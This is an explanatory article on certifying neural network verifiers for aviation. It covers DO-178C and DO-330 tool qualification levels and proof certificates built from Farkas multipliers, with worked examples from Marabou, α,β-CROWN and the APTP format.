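# Checking a neural network verifier's proofs instead of qualifying the verifier: what certification precedent supports

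## What would be checked, and what does qualifying a tool mean?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves as required for every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs that are run, so a verifier's output is attractive as evidence in aviation. A company that wants approval for a product, the applicant, has to convince an authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that the onboard software meets its requirements. But a verifier is also software and can be wrong, so authorities normally expect the applicant to put it through a process called tool qualification before they accept its unchecked output as evidence. Alternatively, the verifier can write its proof to a file, called a certificate, which a small separate program, called the checker,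 can confirm. The applicant would then qualify the checker instead of the verifier.

Getting a certification authority to accept a verifier's answer is now harder than obtaining the answer. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for the company's commercial deep learning toolbox, shows engineers how to run a leading research verifier on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that issue steering advisories to keep aircraft from colliding. The networks are small, with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs each, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the verifier reports that one of them never advises a turn towards an intruding aircraft within a stated range of distances, angles and speeds. The applicant has one line of output and wants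 the authority to accept it as evidence.

### Networks, properties and verdicts

The networks at issue are feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass through the layers in order, with no loops. Each unit in a middle layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(b) = max(0, b), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output layer does not apply ReLU. A unit is in its active phase when ReLU leaves its number unchanged, and in its inactive phase when ReLU outputs zero. Once every unit's phase is fixed, the network reduces to a single linear formula, which most verification methods exploit.

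*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the second computes ReLU(−2 × the first unit's output), and the network's output copies the second. For the input (1, 2), the first unit gives ReLU(−1) = 0, so the second unit and the output are also 0.

A property is a statement about the outputs for all inputs in some set. For the toy network, an example is the requirement that the output stays out of the range 0.25 to 0.5 for every input in the box where x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The verifier works on the negation, which is that some input in the box gives an output between 0.25 and 0.5. This is encoded mathematically as a query, which asks, for a network N and a condition P that describes the bad case, whether some x and y exist with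 N(x) = y and P(x, y) true. No such x and y exist in this example. Within the box, x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1, so the first unit is always active with a value of at least 1. The second unit then receives at most −2 and gives 0, and the output is 0 throughout.

Properties that matter in practice have the same form. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed three networks to the competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. The networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from a window of sensor readings, with 400 to 800 inputs. They are convolutional, but a convolution is also a weighted sum, so the description above still fits. One kind of property requires the estimate to be robust when between 2 and 16 of the inputs shift by 5% to 40%. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when the readings change. A third, a plain if-then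 condition, requires the estimate to fall in a given range when the inputs fall in given ranges.

Testing inputs cannot prove such a property. For a network with five inputs, a grid of a thousand values per input requires 10¹⁵ runs, or about 32 years at a million runs a second, and would still leave gaps between grid points. Proving the property mathematically is also hard. A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and Isac and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even when the property consists only of upper and lower bounds. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Practical verifiers prune the combinations by computing bounds that rule out large groups at once, and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. This pruning accounts for much of the engineering and much of the opportunity for mistakes.

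A verifier's run ends in one of three verdicts. The first is that the property holds, which researchers call "UNSAT" because the query for a violation has no solution. The second is that the property fails ("SAT"), in which case the verifier supplies a counterexample, an input that violates the property. The third is "unknown", which means the verifier ran out of time or gave up.

The first two verdicts differ greatly in what they give a reviewer. If a verifier reports that a property fails, the reviewer can run the network on the counterexample and check the output, regardless of how the verifier found the input or how many bugs it has. The competition relies on this check. Its organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, they put the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation and run its counterexample themselves. In 2025 they discarded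 the output values that the tools had supplied with their counterexamples, because some were missing or did not match what the network computed when the organisers ran it.

A bare "holds" gives the reviewer nothing comparable to run. The reviewer can rerun the verifier, but the same program with the same bug will most likely give the same answer. Isac and colleagues note that verifiers are as error-prone as any other program, and that they repeatedly manipulate large numbers of floating-point equations, so rounding alone may lead to a false conclusion. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for wanting proofs that an external program can check. The competition's scoring reflects the danger, with 10 points for a correct verdict and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one. But a wrong "holds" goes unnoticed if no other tool finds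 a counterexample.

Different tools return "UNSAT" on different grounds, and a reviewer who sees only the verdict cannot tell which grounds apply. SobolBox, a 2025 entrant, samples the input set, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and returns "UNSAT" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes that verdict as high-confidence but unsound, meaning that the method can accept a false claim. The winner, α,β-CROWN, returns "UNSAT" after bounding the network's behaviour over the entire input set.

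### The aviation documents

Three documents govern what an applicant can do with such a verdict. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE developed them jointly and publish them under "DO" and "ED" numbers respectively. DO-178C (ED-12C) is the main document authorities use to approve airborne software. DO-330 (ED-215) covers the qualification of software tools. DO-333 (ED-216) is a supplement on formal methods, meaning mathematical proof about a precise model of the software, and it lets an applicant use such proof in place of some reviews, analyses and tests. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide by AdaCore, which sells compilers and verification tools, describes almost all of DO-178C's verification objectives as candidates for formal methods, but acknowledges that experience with replacing tests this way is limited.

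None of the three is law. Two advisory documents, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), describe them as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. In Europe, an applicant who wants to use another way has to show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval for that product.

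DO-178C lists objectives the applicant must meet and leaves the method open. The number of objectives depends on the software level, which the aircraft's safety assessment assigns according to the worst effect a software malfunction could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect). Cofer (2015), a Rockwell Collins engineer, counts 71 objectives at level A in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, a talk to formal methods researchers. An applicant earns certification credit for an activity when an authority accepts that it satisfies one of the objectives.

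In Cofer's summary of the rules, a tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and the applicant uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178C calls for. Qualification is meant to ensure that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. A neural network verifier might therefore not need qualification if a checker verifies its proofs.

### Three criteria and five levels

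How demanding qualification is depends first on what damage a faulty tool could do. DO-178C distinguishes three cases, which Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, sets out as follows:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. The usual example is a generator that turns a design model into source code.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a verification activity and could fail to detect an error, and the applicant also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development activity.
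- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, and criterion 2 does not apply.

The same program can fall under criterion 2 in one project and criterion 3 in another, depending on what the applicant claims. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) gives the example of a program that checks source code against a coding standard, which falls under criterion 3 if the applicant seeks credit only for conformance to that standard. *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* (Lawford) gives a criterion 2 example, in which an applicant proves that code conforms to its low-level requirements and then argues that unit tests are no longer necessary. DO-178C combines several verification activities so that one catches what another misses. Criterion 2 covers the removal of one of these activities, and its requirements are stricter than those of criterion 3 for the two highest software levels.

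Criterion and software level together give the tool qualification level, or TQL, from 1 (most demanding) to 5 (least):

| Software level (worst effect of a failure) | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (catastrophic) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B (hazardous) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C (major) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D (minor) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier reads a finished network and returns a result. None of its output goes into the aircraft, so criterion 1 does not apply. If the applicant claims credit only for the property that the verifier proved, criterion 3 applies and the verifier needs TQL-5 at any software level. If the applicant also uses the proof to justify skipping other work, criterion 2 applies, and the verifier needs TQL-4 at levels A and B.

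### What qualification would ask of a research verifier

TQL-5 requires less than researchers tend to fear. Lawford counts 14 objectives, most of which concern installing the tool, communicating with the certification authority, and writing the tool operational requirements, which state what the user needs the tool to do in the project. The main evidence is a set of test cases showing that the tool meets those requirements. Pothon's 2013 paper says that a user can assemble all of this without any data from the tool's developer. TQL-4 adds 24 objectives by Lawford's count. Someone must write requirements for everything the tool does, describe its architecture, and verify the tool against those requirements. A university group is unlikely to have such records, and an applicant who cannot get them may fall back to TQL-5 and claim less credit.

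The paperwork for qualifying the verifier at TQL-5 may well be feasible, so the case against qualification cannot rest on its being impossible. There are two better reasons for doubt.

The most important requirement for a verifier is that it never returns "holds" for a property that fails, and this is hard to establish by testing. An applicant can run the verifier on a few hundred queries with known answers, but a test suite of that size can easily miss a dangerous bug that appears only under an unusual combination of layer type, bound and rounding. DO-333 requires the method to be sound, but Cofer is explicit that this requirement does not extend to the tool. According to Cofer, peer-reviewed papers typically supply the evidence for the method, and the correctness of the program that implements it is left to tool qualification. A verifier could therefore use a sound method, pass its qualification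 tests, and still contain an error in its code.

The other ground is that tools change. A tool is qualified for a particular project, and AdaCore's guide notes that until then a vendor's tool is at best "qualifiable". Pothon explains that an applicant can reuse an earlier qualification without further analysis only if the tool version, operational requirements and environment are the same and the TQL is no higher than before. Any change to the tool requires an analysis of what to verify again. Research verifiers fit badly into this scheme. The α,β-CROWN entry for 2025 runs on graphics processors through the PyTorch and CUDA libraries, calls the commercial optimiser Gurobi on some problems, and included a pruning framework that its developers had added that year. In the competition report, they advise using the competition version only to reproduce the results and the main version for everything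 else. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research verifier for conventional software, describes the same conflict, in which every release that changes what the tool can do may require a new qualification. An applicant who freezes a version avoids requalification but gives up later improvements, and with them perhaps the ability to verify a larger network.

Hardly anyone has tried to qualify formal methods tools, so there is little experience to draw on. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, such tools had rarely gone through qualification when the agency, with encouragement from the FAA, commissioned a study of the problem that ran from 2014 to 2016.

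### Two routes

*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) considered both qualifying a verification tool and checking its proofs instead. The tools were model checkers, which search the possible states of a system design for violations of a requirement, but the choice is the same for neural network verifiers.

An applicant can qualify either the verifier or a proof checker. Qualifying the verifier takes effort once for each version and project, after which every verdict within the qualified scope counts without further work. If the applicant qualifies the checker instead, the verifier must produce a certificate with every "holds" verdict showing why no counterexample exists, and the verdict counts only after the checker accepts the certificate. The recurring work then comes with each verdict rather than each version of the verifier. The applicant can change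 the verifier every week, or switch to a competitor's, as long as the certificates stay in a form the checker can read. A bug in the verifier also becomes less dangerous, because if it corrupts the proof, a sound checker rejects the certificate and the applicant loses only time. A "fails" verdict needs no certificate or checker, since running the counterexample is enough to confirm it, and an "unknown" verdict provides no certification credit on either route.

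Cofer sketched the checker arrangement on a slide in 2015 and asked beside it, "What could go wrong?" For neural networks, several conditions must hold. Verifiers that can handle the applicant's networks must be able to write certificates that a simple program can check in reasonable time. The aviation rules must treat the checker's run as verification of the verifier's output for the applicant's objective, and it matters which TQL the checker then needs. The checker must be simple enough to trust and separate enough from the verifier that one mistake does not cause both to give the same wrong result. The query that the checker reads must describe the network that will fly, including its arithmetic. Finally, an authority must be willing to accept the result.

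## What does a proof certificate for a neural network contain?

A certificate is mostly a list of numbers. The verifier divides the input set into cases simple enough to settle with linear arithmetic and records a set of multipliers for each case. The checker multiplies the constraints of the case by these numbers and adds the results. If the sum is an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −0.5, no input in that case violates the property. The checker must also confirm that the cases together cover the whole input set. Checking takes little more than basic arithmetic because the verifier has already done the hard part, which is finding good cases and multipliers.

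The following network is small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Two hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. The claim is that y is always below 2.5.

### From the property to a set of constraints

The verifier starts by negating the claim, so it looks for an input that gives y ≥ 2.5. It introduces the names z₁ and z₂ for the numbers that enter the two ReLUs, which turns the search into a query with four kinds of constraint:

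- Input bounds: −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.
- Equations from the weights: z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and y = h₁ + h₂.
- The negated claim: y ≥ 2.5.
- ReLU constraints: h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂).

Only the ReLU constraints are nonlinear. Without them, the query would be a linear program, which standard algorithms solve quickly even with many thousands of unknowns. A larger network gives a query of the same form, with one equation per unit and one ReLU constraint per hidden unit.

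Verifiers therefore first try replacing the ReLU constraints with slightly more permissive linear ones. If the permissive version has no solution, neither does the original query. The crudest replacement uses intervals. Since z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2 and 2, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4, which does not rule out y ≥ 2.5.

The triangle relaxation is tighter. Between z = −2 and z = 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from the point (−2, 0) to the point (2, 2), which gives h ≤ 0.5z + 1. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this line encloses a triangle that contains the graph. (For an input between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the line is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).) Adding the two upper lines gives

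y ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 + 0.5z₂ + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

That is still not enough. At the input (1, 0), for example, both hidden units output 1, but the relaxation allows each to be as high as 1.5. Although the true maximum of y is 2, the verifier has to split into cases to prove a bound below 2.5.

### Splitting into cases

A ReLU constraint is linear within each phase: z ≥ 0 and h = z when the unit is active, and z ≤ 0 and h = 0 when it is inactive. The verifier therefore treats the two phases as separate branches. Both branches include z = 0, but this overlap is harmless because the split is sound as long as every input belongs to at least one branch.

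Suppose the verifier splits on h₁ first. If h₁ is inactive, then y = h₂, and the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1. The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where it equals 2. This rules out y ≥ 2.5, so the verifier does not need to split on h₂ in this branch.

If h₁ is active, the triangle relaxation of h₂ still allows y to reach 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the verifier splits again, on h₂. If h₂ is active, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, and if it is inactive, y = x₁ + x₂. In both cases y is at most 2.

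The search forms a tree. The root is the original query, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the three cases that the verifier settled: "off" (h₁ inactive), "on/on" (both active) and "on/off" (h₁ active, h₂ inactive). There are three leaves instead of four because the verifier settled the "off" case without splitting it. The length of a certificate depends on the size of the tree that the verifier found. Isac and colleagues point out that no known method guarantees short proofs. If every true property had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which would settle a major open problem.

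### Why multipliers prove that a leaf is empty

At each leaf, the verifier has a list of linear inequalities and asserts that no point satisfies all of them. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, provides the evidence. Write the list as Av ≤ b, where v is the vector of unknowns and each row of A, with the matching entry of b, is one inequality. (An equation counts as two inequalities, one in each direction.) Exactly one of the following is then true:

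1. Some v satisfies Av ≤ b.
2. There is a vector λ of multipliers, none of them negative, with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

A list of inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them cancels every unknown and leaves 0 ≤ (a negative number).

Such a λ proves that no v satisfies every row. Multiplying true inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them gives another true inequality, so any v that satisfied every row would also satisfy the weighted sum. But the unknowns cancel in that sum, leaving 0 ≤ λᵀb, which is false because λᵀb is negative.

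The converse, that suitable multipliers exist whenever the list has no solution, is harder to prove. It guarantees that the verifier can find multipliers to record, but the checker does not rely on it. A reviewer needs only the short argument in the previous paragraph to trust an accepted leaf.

These are the multipliers for the example. A dash means that the constraint does not belong to that leaf.

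| Constraint | Origin | "off" | "on/on" | "on/off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y − h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0 | output equation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −y ≤ −2.5 | negated claim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | input bound | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ ≤ 1 | input bound | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −x₂ ≤ 1 | input bound | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ ≤ 0 | h₁ inactive | 1 | – | – |
| h₁ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | h₁ active | – | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 1 | triangle relaxation of h₂ | 1 | – | – |
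| h₂ − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | h₂ active | – | 1 | – |
| h₂ ≤ 0 | h₂ inactive | – | – | 1 |
| **Sum** | | 0 ≤ −0.5 | 0 ≤ −0.5 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

For the "on/on" leaf, the left-hand sides add up to

(y − h₁ − h₂) − y + 2x₁ + (h₁ − x₁ − x₂) + (h₂ − x₁ + x₂) = 0,

and the right-hand sides to −2.5 + 2 = −0.5. The other two columns work in the same way. The leaves contain further constraints that the table omits, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 when h₁ is active, and their multipliers are zero.

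The triangle row is not part of the query. The verifier deduced it from the bounds of −2 and 2 on z₂, and the checker has to confirm that deduction before using the row. Otherwise a faulty verifier could add an invalid constraint and derive a contradiction from it. The multipliers are not unique. The "off" leaf has a simpler refutation that uses h₂ ≤ 2 in place of the triangle row and the input bounds, and a checker should accept either refutation.

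A false claim has no such certificate. Suppose the claim were that y stays below 1.5, which is false because y = 2 at the input (1, 0). The multipliers for "on/on" would still cancel every unknown, but they would leave 0 ≤ 0.5, which is true. No other multipliers would produce a contradiction either, because the point (1, 0) satisfies every constraint in that leaf and therefore every weighted sum of them.

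### Two certificates that a checker rejects

Suppose a bug in the verifier drops the "on/off" leaf from the file. The remaining two leaves are correct, and so are their multipliers. But the input (0, 1) gives z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which is the missing case, so the certificate doesn't cover it. A checker finds the gap from the shape of the tree, without any arithmetic on multipliers. The split on h₂ should have one branch with z₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ = z₂ and another with z₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0. The checker finds only one of them and rejects the certificate. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that works this way and also catches a branch with the wrong condition. If the file had z₂ ≤ −1 instead of z₂ ≤ 0, no branch would cover inputs with z₂ between −1 and 0, and the checker would reject the certificate.

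Now suppose all three leaves are present, but in the "on/on" leaf the multiplier for h₂ − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 is 0.5 instead of 1. The checker adds up the rows and gets

0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5h₂ ≤ −0.5.

The unknowns no longer cancel, and the inequality can be satisfied by x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The leaf therefore has no valid refutation, and the checker rejects the file. The checker must also reject any negative multiplier on an inequality, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality and the sum would prove nothing.

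The claim about y is true in both examples, so a rejection shows only that this file does not prove the property, not that the property is false. Wrong multipliers occur in practice, mostly because verifiers compute them with rounded numbers. When Isac and colleagues checked about 1.46 million leaves from ACAS Xu proofs, 77 failed. Each leaf is a separate problem, so they could recheck those 77 with cvc5, a general-purpose solver for formulas with arithmetic, which found all of them empty. If the second solver also writes proofs, its proof can replace the faulty one in the tree.

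### Marabou's format

Isac and colleagues built their method into Marabou, an academic verifier that solves the linear part of each case with the Simplex algorithm. Marabou's certificates follow the scheme above, with two changes that make them shorter.

Simplex works with equations and with a lower and an upper bound for each variable, written AV = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u. (A constant in an equation becomes an extra variable whose two bounds are equal.) Isac and colleagues adapt Farkas' lemma to this form. The constraints have no solution exactly when some vector w, with one entry per equation, makes wᵀAV negative for every V within the bounds. Such a w rules out a solution because any solution would make wᵀAV zero. The entries of w may have either sign, because an equation stays true when multiplied by a negative number.

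The bounds now need no multipliers. The checker combines the equations into a single row, replaces each variable with its upper bound where its coefficient is positive and its lower bound where the coefficient is negative, and accepts the leaf if the result is below zero. In the "on/on" leaf of the example, the equations are

1. x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
2. x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0
3. h₁ + h₂ − y = 0
4. z₁ − h₁ = 0 (h₁ active)
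5. z₂ − h₂ = 0 (h₂ active)

and the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) combines them into 2x₁ − y = 0. The largest value that 2x₁ − y can take is 2 × 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it can never be zero.

Marabou gets these vectors from the simplex algorithm, which adds multiples of equations to one another. The verifier records which multiples it used, and when it reaches an equation that the bounds cannot satisfy, that record is the certificate for the leaf. Keeping the record added 5.7% to the running time on average in the ACAS Xu tests.

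During bound tightening, a verifier deduces new bounds from old ones, often thousands of times in a run. Storing a proof for each deduction would fill the memory with steps that mostly turn out not to matter. Marabou instead keeps two vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector records how that bound follows from the bounds that the query and the splits supplied. With m equations and n variables, storage grows with n × m, regardless of the number of deductions.

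The toy network from the previous section shows how the vectors are built. Its inputs satisfy x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1, and both hidden units are active in the leaf considered here. The numbers entering the two units are b₁ and b₂, and their outputs are f₁ and f₂. The first equation, b₁ = x₁ − x₂, gives b₁ ≥ 1, with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The fourth, f₁ = b₁, then gives f₁ ≥ 1, with the vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). The second, b₂ = −2f₁, gives b₂ ≤ −2, and its vector is −2 times the previous one plus (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), or (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). But b₂ cannot be negative if the second unit is active, so the leaf is empty. The final vector combines the original equations into −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, whose left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot equal 0. Of these vectors, the checker needs and receives only the last.

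The other change concerns bounds that a verifier deduces through a ReLU whose phase is still open. No combination of equations can justify those, because a ReLU is not an equation. Marabou records each one as a lemma. In later work on shrinking these proofs, Isac and colleagues describe a lemma as having three parts: the bound that the deduction starts from, the bound that it arrives at, and a vector that proves the starting bound. The 2022 format also names the rule that connects the two bounds. For a unit with input z and output h, it allows five rules:

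- If z ≤ c and c is positive, then h ≤ c.
- If z ≤ c and c is zero or negative, then h ≤ 0.
- If h ≤ c, then z ≤ c.
- If z ≥ c and c is positive, then h ≥ c.
- If h ≥ c and c is positive, then z ≥ c.

The list matters to an applicant because the checker must implement every rule in advance. If a verifier's developers invent a new way to deduce bounds through a ReLU, they must either express it in terms of the existing rules or ask for a new rule to be added to the checker. The applicant would then have to qualify the changed checker again.

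With one lemma, the worked example fits into Marabou's format as follows. The numbers in each vector refer to the equations above, in order.

| Place in the tree | Constraints added by the split | Content | What the checker computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | Lemma: z₂ ≤ 2, so h₂ ≤ 2; vector (0, 1, 0) | z₂ = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 + 1 = 2 |
| "off" leaf | z₁ ≤ 0, h₁ = 0 | Vector (0, 0, 1) | h₁ + h₂ − y ≤ 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
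| h₁ active | z₁ ≥ 0, h₁ = z₁ | No vector; two branches follow | Both phases of h₂ are present |
| "on/on" leaf | z₂ ≥ 0, h₂ = z₂ | Vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 2x₁ − y ≤ 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| "on/off" leaf | z₂ ≤ 0, h₂ = 0 | Vector (1, 0, 1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ + h₂ − y ≤ 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

Marabou writes this tree to a file in JSON, a text format for structured data. According to Desmartin and colleagues, every node holds its split and a list of lemmas. An inner node also holds its branches, and a leaf also holds its contradiction vector. The proof also contains the equations, the bounds and the list of ReLU constraints.

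The certificate carries its own copy of the problem, so a checker that didn't verify this copy could accept a valid proof about the wrong network. Isac and colleagues' checker therefore first compares the root of the proof tree with the original query. It then goes through the tree depth first. At each node, it adds the constraints from the split, checks the lemmas and adds their bounds, and confirms that the branches match the two phases of a ReLU in the query. At each leaf, it computes the combined row and tests whether its maximum is negative. None of these steps requires division, which removes one source of numerical problems, but additions and multiplications can still introduce rounding errors unless the checker uses exact arithmetic.

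Two details limit what an accepted file proves. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts to search, and the 2022 version began producing the proof only after that step, so the certificate did not cover the simplification. The 2023 checker by Desmartin and colleagues makes lemma checking optional to save time. Later vectors rely on bounds from lemmas, so one wrong lemma can make a whole branch look empty. An applicant would therefore have to turn lemma checking on.

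### Certificates for bound propagation with branching

Most of the fastest verifiers use bound propagation, which pushes linear bounds through the network one layer at a time, instead of running Simplex at every leaf. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branching. To prove that some quantity F is positive on a box of inputs, the program computes a linear function that never exceeds F and finds its minimum over the box. If the minimum is positive, F is positive on the whole box. If not, the program splits the problem and repeats the process on the parts, handling tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor.

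In the worked example, F is 2.5 − y, and the earlier calculation of y ≤ x₁ + 2 was a bound propagation. It started from the output, replaced each h with the upper line of its triangle, and then replaced each z with its formula in the inputs. Each replacement adds a non-negative multiple of a true inequality, and Farkas multipliers record these multiples. The "off" column of the multiplier table is a bound propagation written in that form, so a verifier of this kind could, in principle, write the same sort of certificate as Marabou.

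A complete certificate would be much larger than those multipliers suggest. The upper line for a unit depends on the bounds for that unit's input, and in a deep network those bounds come from an earlier propagation through the preceding layers. Each bound needs its own justification, so a case with a thousand undecided units may require up to two thousand supporting bounds to establish the final sum.

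*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) stores these intermediate results and has the checker recompute them. It is a framework for describing and verifying networks in Lean, a proof assistant that can check mathematical proofs by machine. Its certificate format for α,β-CROWN contains an interval for each ReLU input, linear bounds for each operation in the network, and a slope α for each ReLU whose phase is open. The slope sets the lower bound on a unit's output where the proof uses one. For any α between 0 and 1, the line h = αz never rises above the ReLU graph, and the verifier tunes α to get the tightest result. An optional vector, β, records which units a split has fixed as active or inactive. The checker repeats the calculation for each operation in turn and accepts only if the stored bounds match its own. This amounts to rerunning the verifier's last successful calculation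 without the search for good slopes and splits. For a branching proof, the checker must also confirm that no case is missing, as it must for Marabou.

A far shorter file is possible if the checker does more of the work. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, propose a format called APTP, for "activation pattern tree proof", that lists only the cases. They added it to α,β-CROWN, to Marabou, and to NeuralSAT, a verifier that borrows its search method from logic solvers. For the worked example, with N_1 and N_2 as names for the two hidden units, the central part of an APTP file would read:

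```
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (< N_2 0))))
```

Each line that begins with "and" is one leaf. The file also declares the variables and restates the input range and the negated claim, but it contains no weights or multipliers. The checker reads the weights from the same network file that the verifier used.

The APTP checker first tests whether the listed patterns form a proper tree, so it would catch the missing leaf from the earlier example. The proof contains no multipliers, so the checker cannot encounter a wrong one. For each leaf, it builds the linear constraints afresh and uses an optimisation program to test whether they have a solution. Units that the leaf leaves open, such as h₂ in the "off" case, become variables that can only be 0 or 1, and the optimiser may have to split on these itself. A leaf can therefore be a substantial problem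 to solve. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports that, in its tests, a proof from α,β-CROWN had 230 leaves on average and left about 414 units open, while one from NeuralSAT had 95 leaves and left about 601 open.

An APTP file is therefore closer to a plan for dividing up the work than to a proof in the sense of Farkas' lemma. Even a file with a single leaf and no splits would be valid, though the checker's optimiser would then have to solve the entire verification problem alone. This makes the format easy for almost any branching verifier to produce, including ones whose internal bounds would be awkward to record. But it also enlarges the trusted base. The checker has only about 800 lines of its own code, yet it calls Gurobi, a large commercial optimiser, to decide every leaf, and the argument for its correctness depends on Gurobi being right.

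That assumption undoes part of the benefit for certification, because an applicant who qualified this checker would have to account for Gurobi as well. A checker for Farkas vectors needs only addition, multiplication and comparison. An error in Gurobi could also produce wrong results in both the verifier and the checker, since NeuralSAT uses Gurobi for its own linear programs, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), and α,β-CROWN calls it on some problems. Duong and colleagues suggest running several solvers to guard against this. Alternatively, the optimiser could output Farkas multipliers for each leaf, after any units that are still open have been split, and a simpler program could check them.

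## Which neural network verifiers produce certificates, and at what cost?

Only a handful of verifiers produce certificates, and they handle much smaller networks than the fastest verifiers can handle without producing them. On ACAS Xu, researchers have obtained complete proofs for roughly 100 of the 135 standard queries on which the property holds. The three best verifiers answer all 135 without proofs, often within a few seconds each. For an applicant, the missing certificates are a bigger problem than the difference in speed, because a certification project can spend days on a query.

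### The 2022 experiment

Isac and colleagues ran their proof-producing version of Marabou on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. They tested four properties on every network, for a total of 180 queries, and Marabou returned "holds" on 113. The proofs averaged about 13,000 leaves per query.

The added running time of 5.7% probably understates how much producing proofs slows Marabou down. The team had adapted only some of Marabou's many routines for tightening bounds to record proofs and switched the others off for the experiment, so the figure most likely leaves out the time lost by doing without them. Checking a proof took less time than finding it, but the paper gives the difference as "a factor of 66.5%", which could mean that checking took either a third or two-thirds as long.

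The 77 leaves that failed to check were about one in 19,000, but a single bad leaf invalidates a whole certificate, and the failures affected 16 of the 113 queries (14%). Most of the 16 had only a few bad leaves, but one had many, which the team attributed to numerical problems in the query. Rechecking the 77 leaves with cvc5 took under 20 seconds each and confirmed that Marabou's verdicts were right and only its evidence was faulty. An applicant who relied on this repair without proofs from cvc5 would have to add cvc5 to the trusted base.

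Marabou's proof checker is not very separate from the verifier. It is implemented within Marabou, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

### PICID and proofs in a standard format

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to Marabou that combines it with CaDiCaL, a solver for true-or-false formulas. CaDiCaL tracks which combinations of phases remain open, and Marabou does the linear arithmetic. PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a format that general-purpose solvers such as cvc5 already use, and Carcara, an existing program by other developers, checks them. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than PICID, but nobody has formally verified it.

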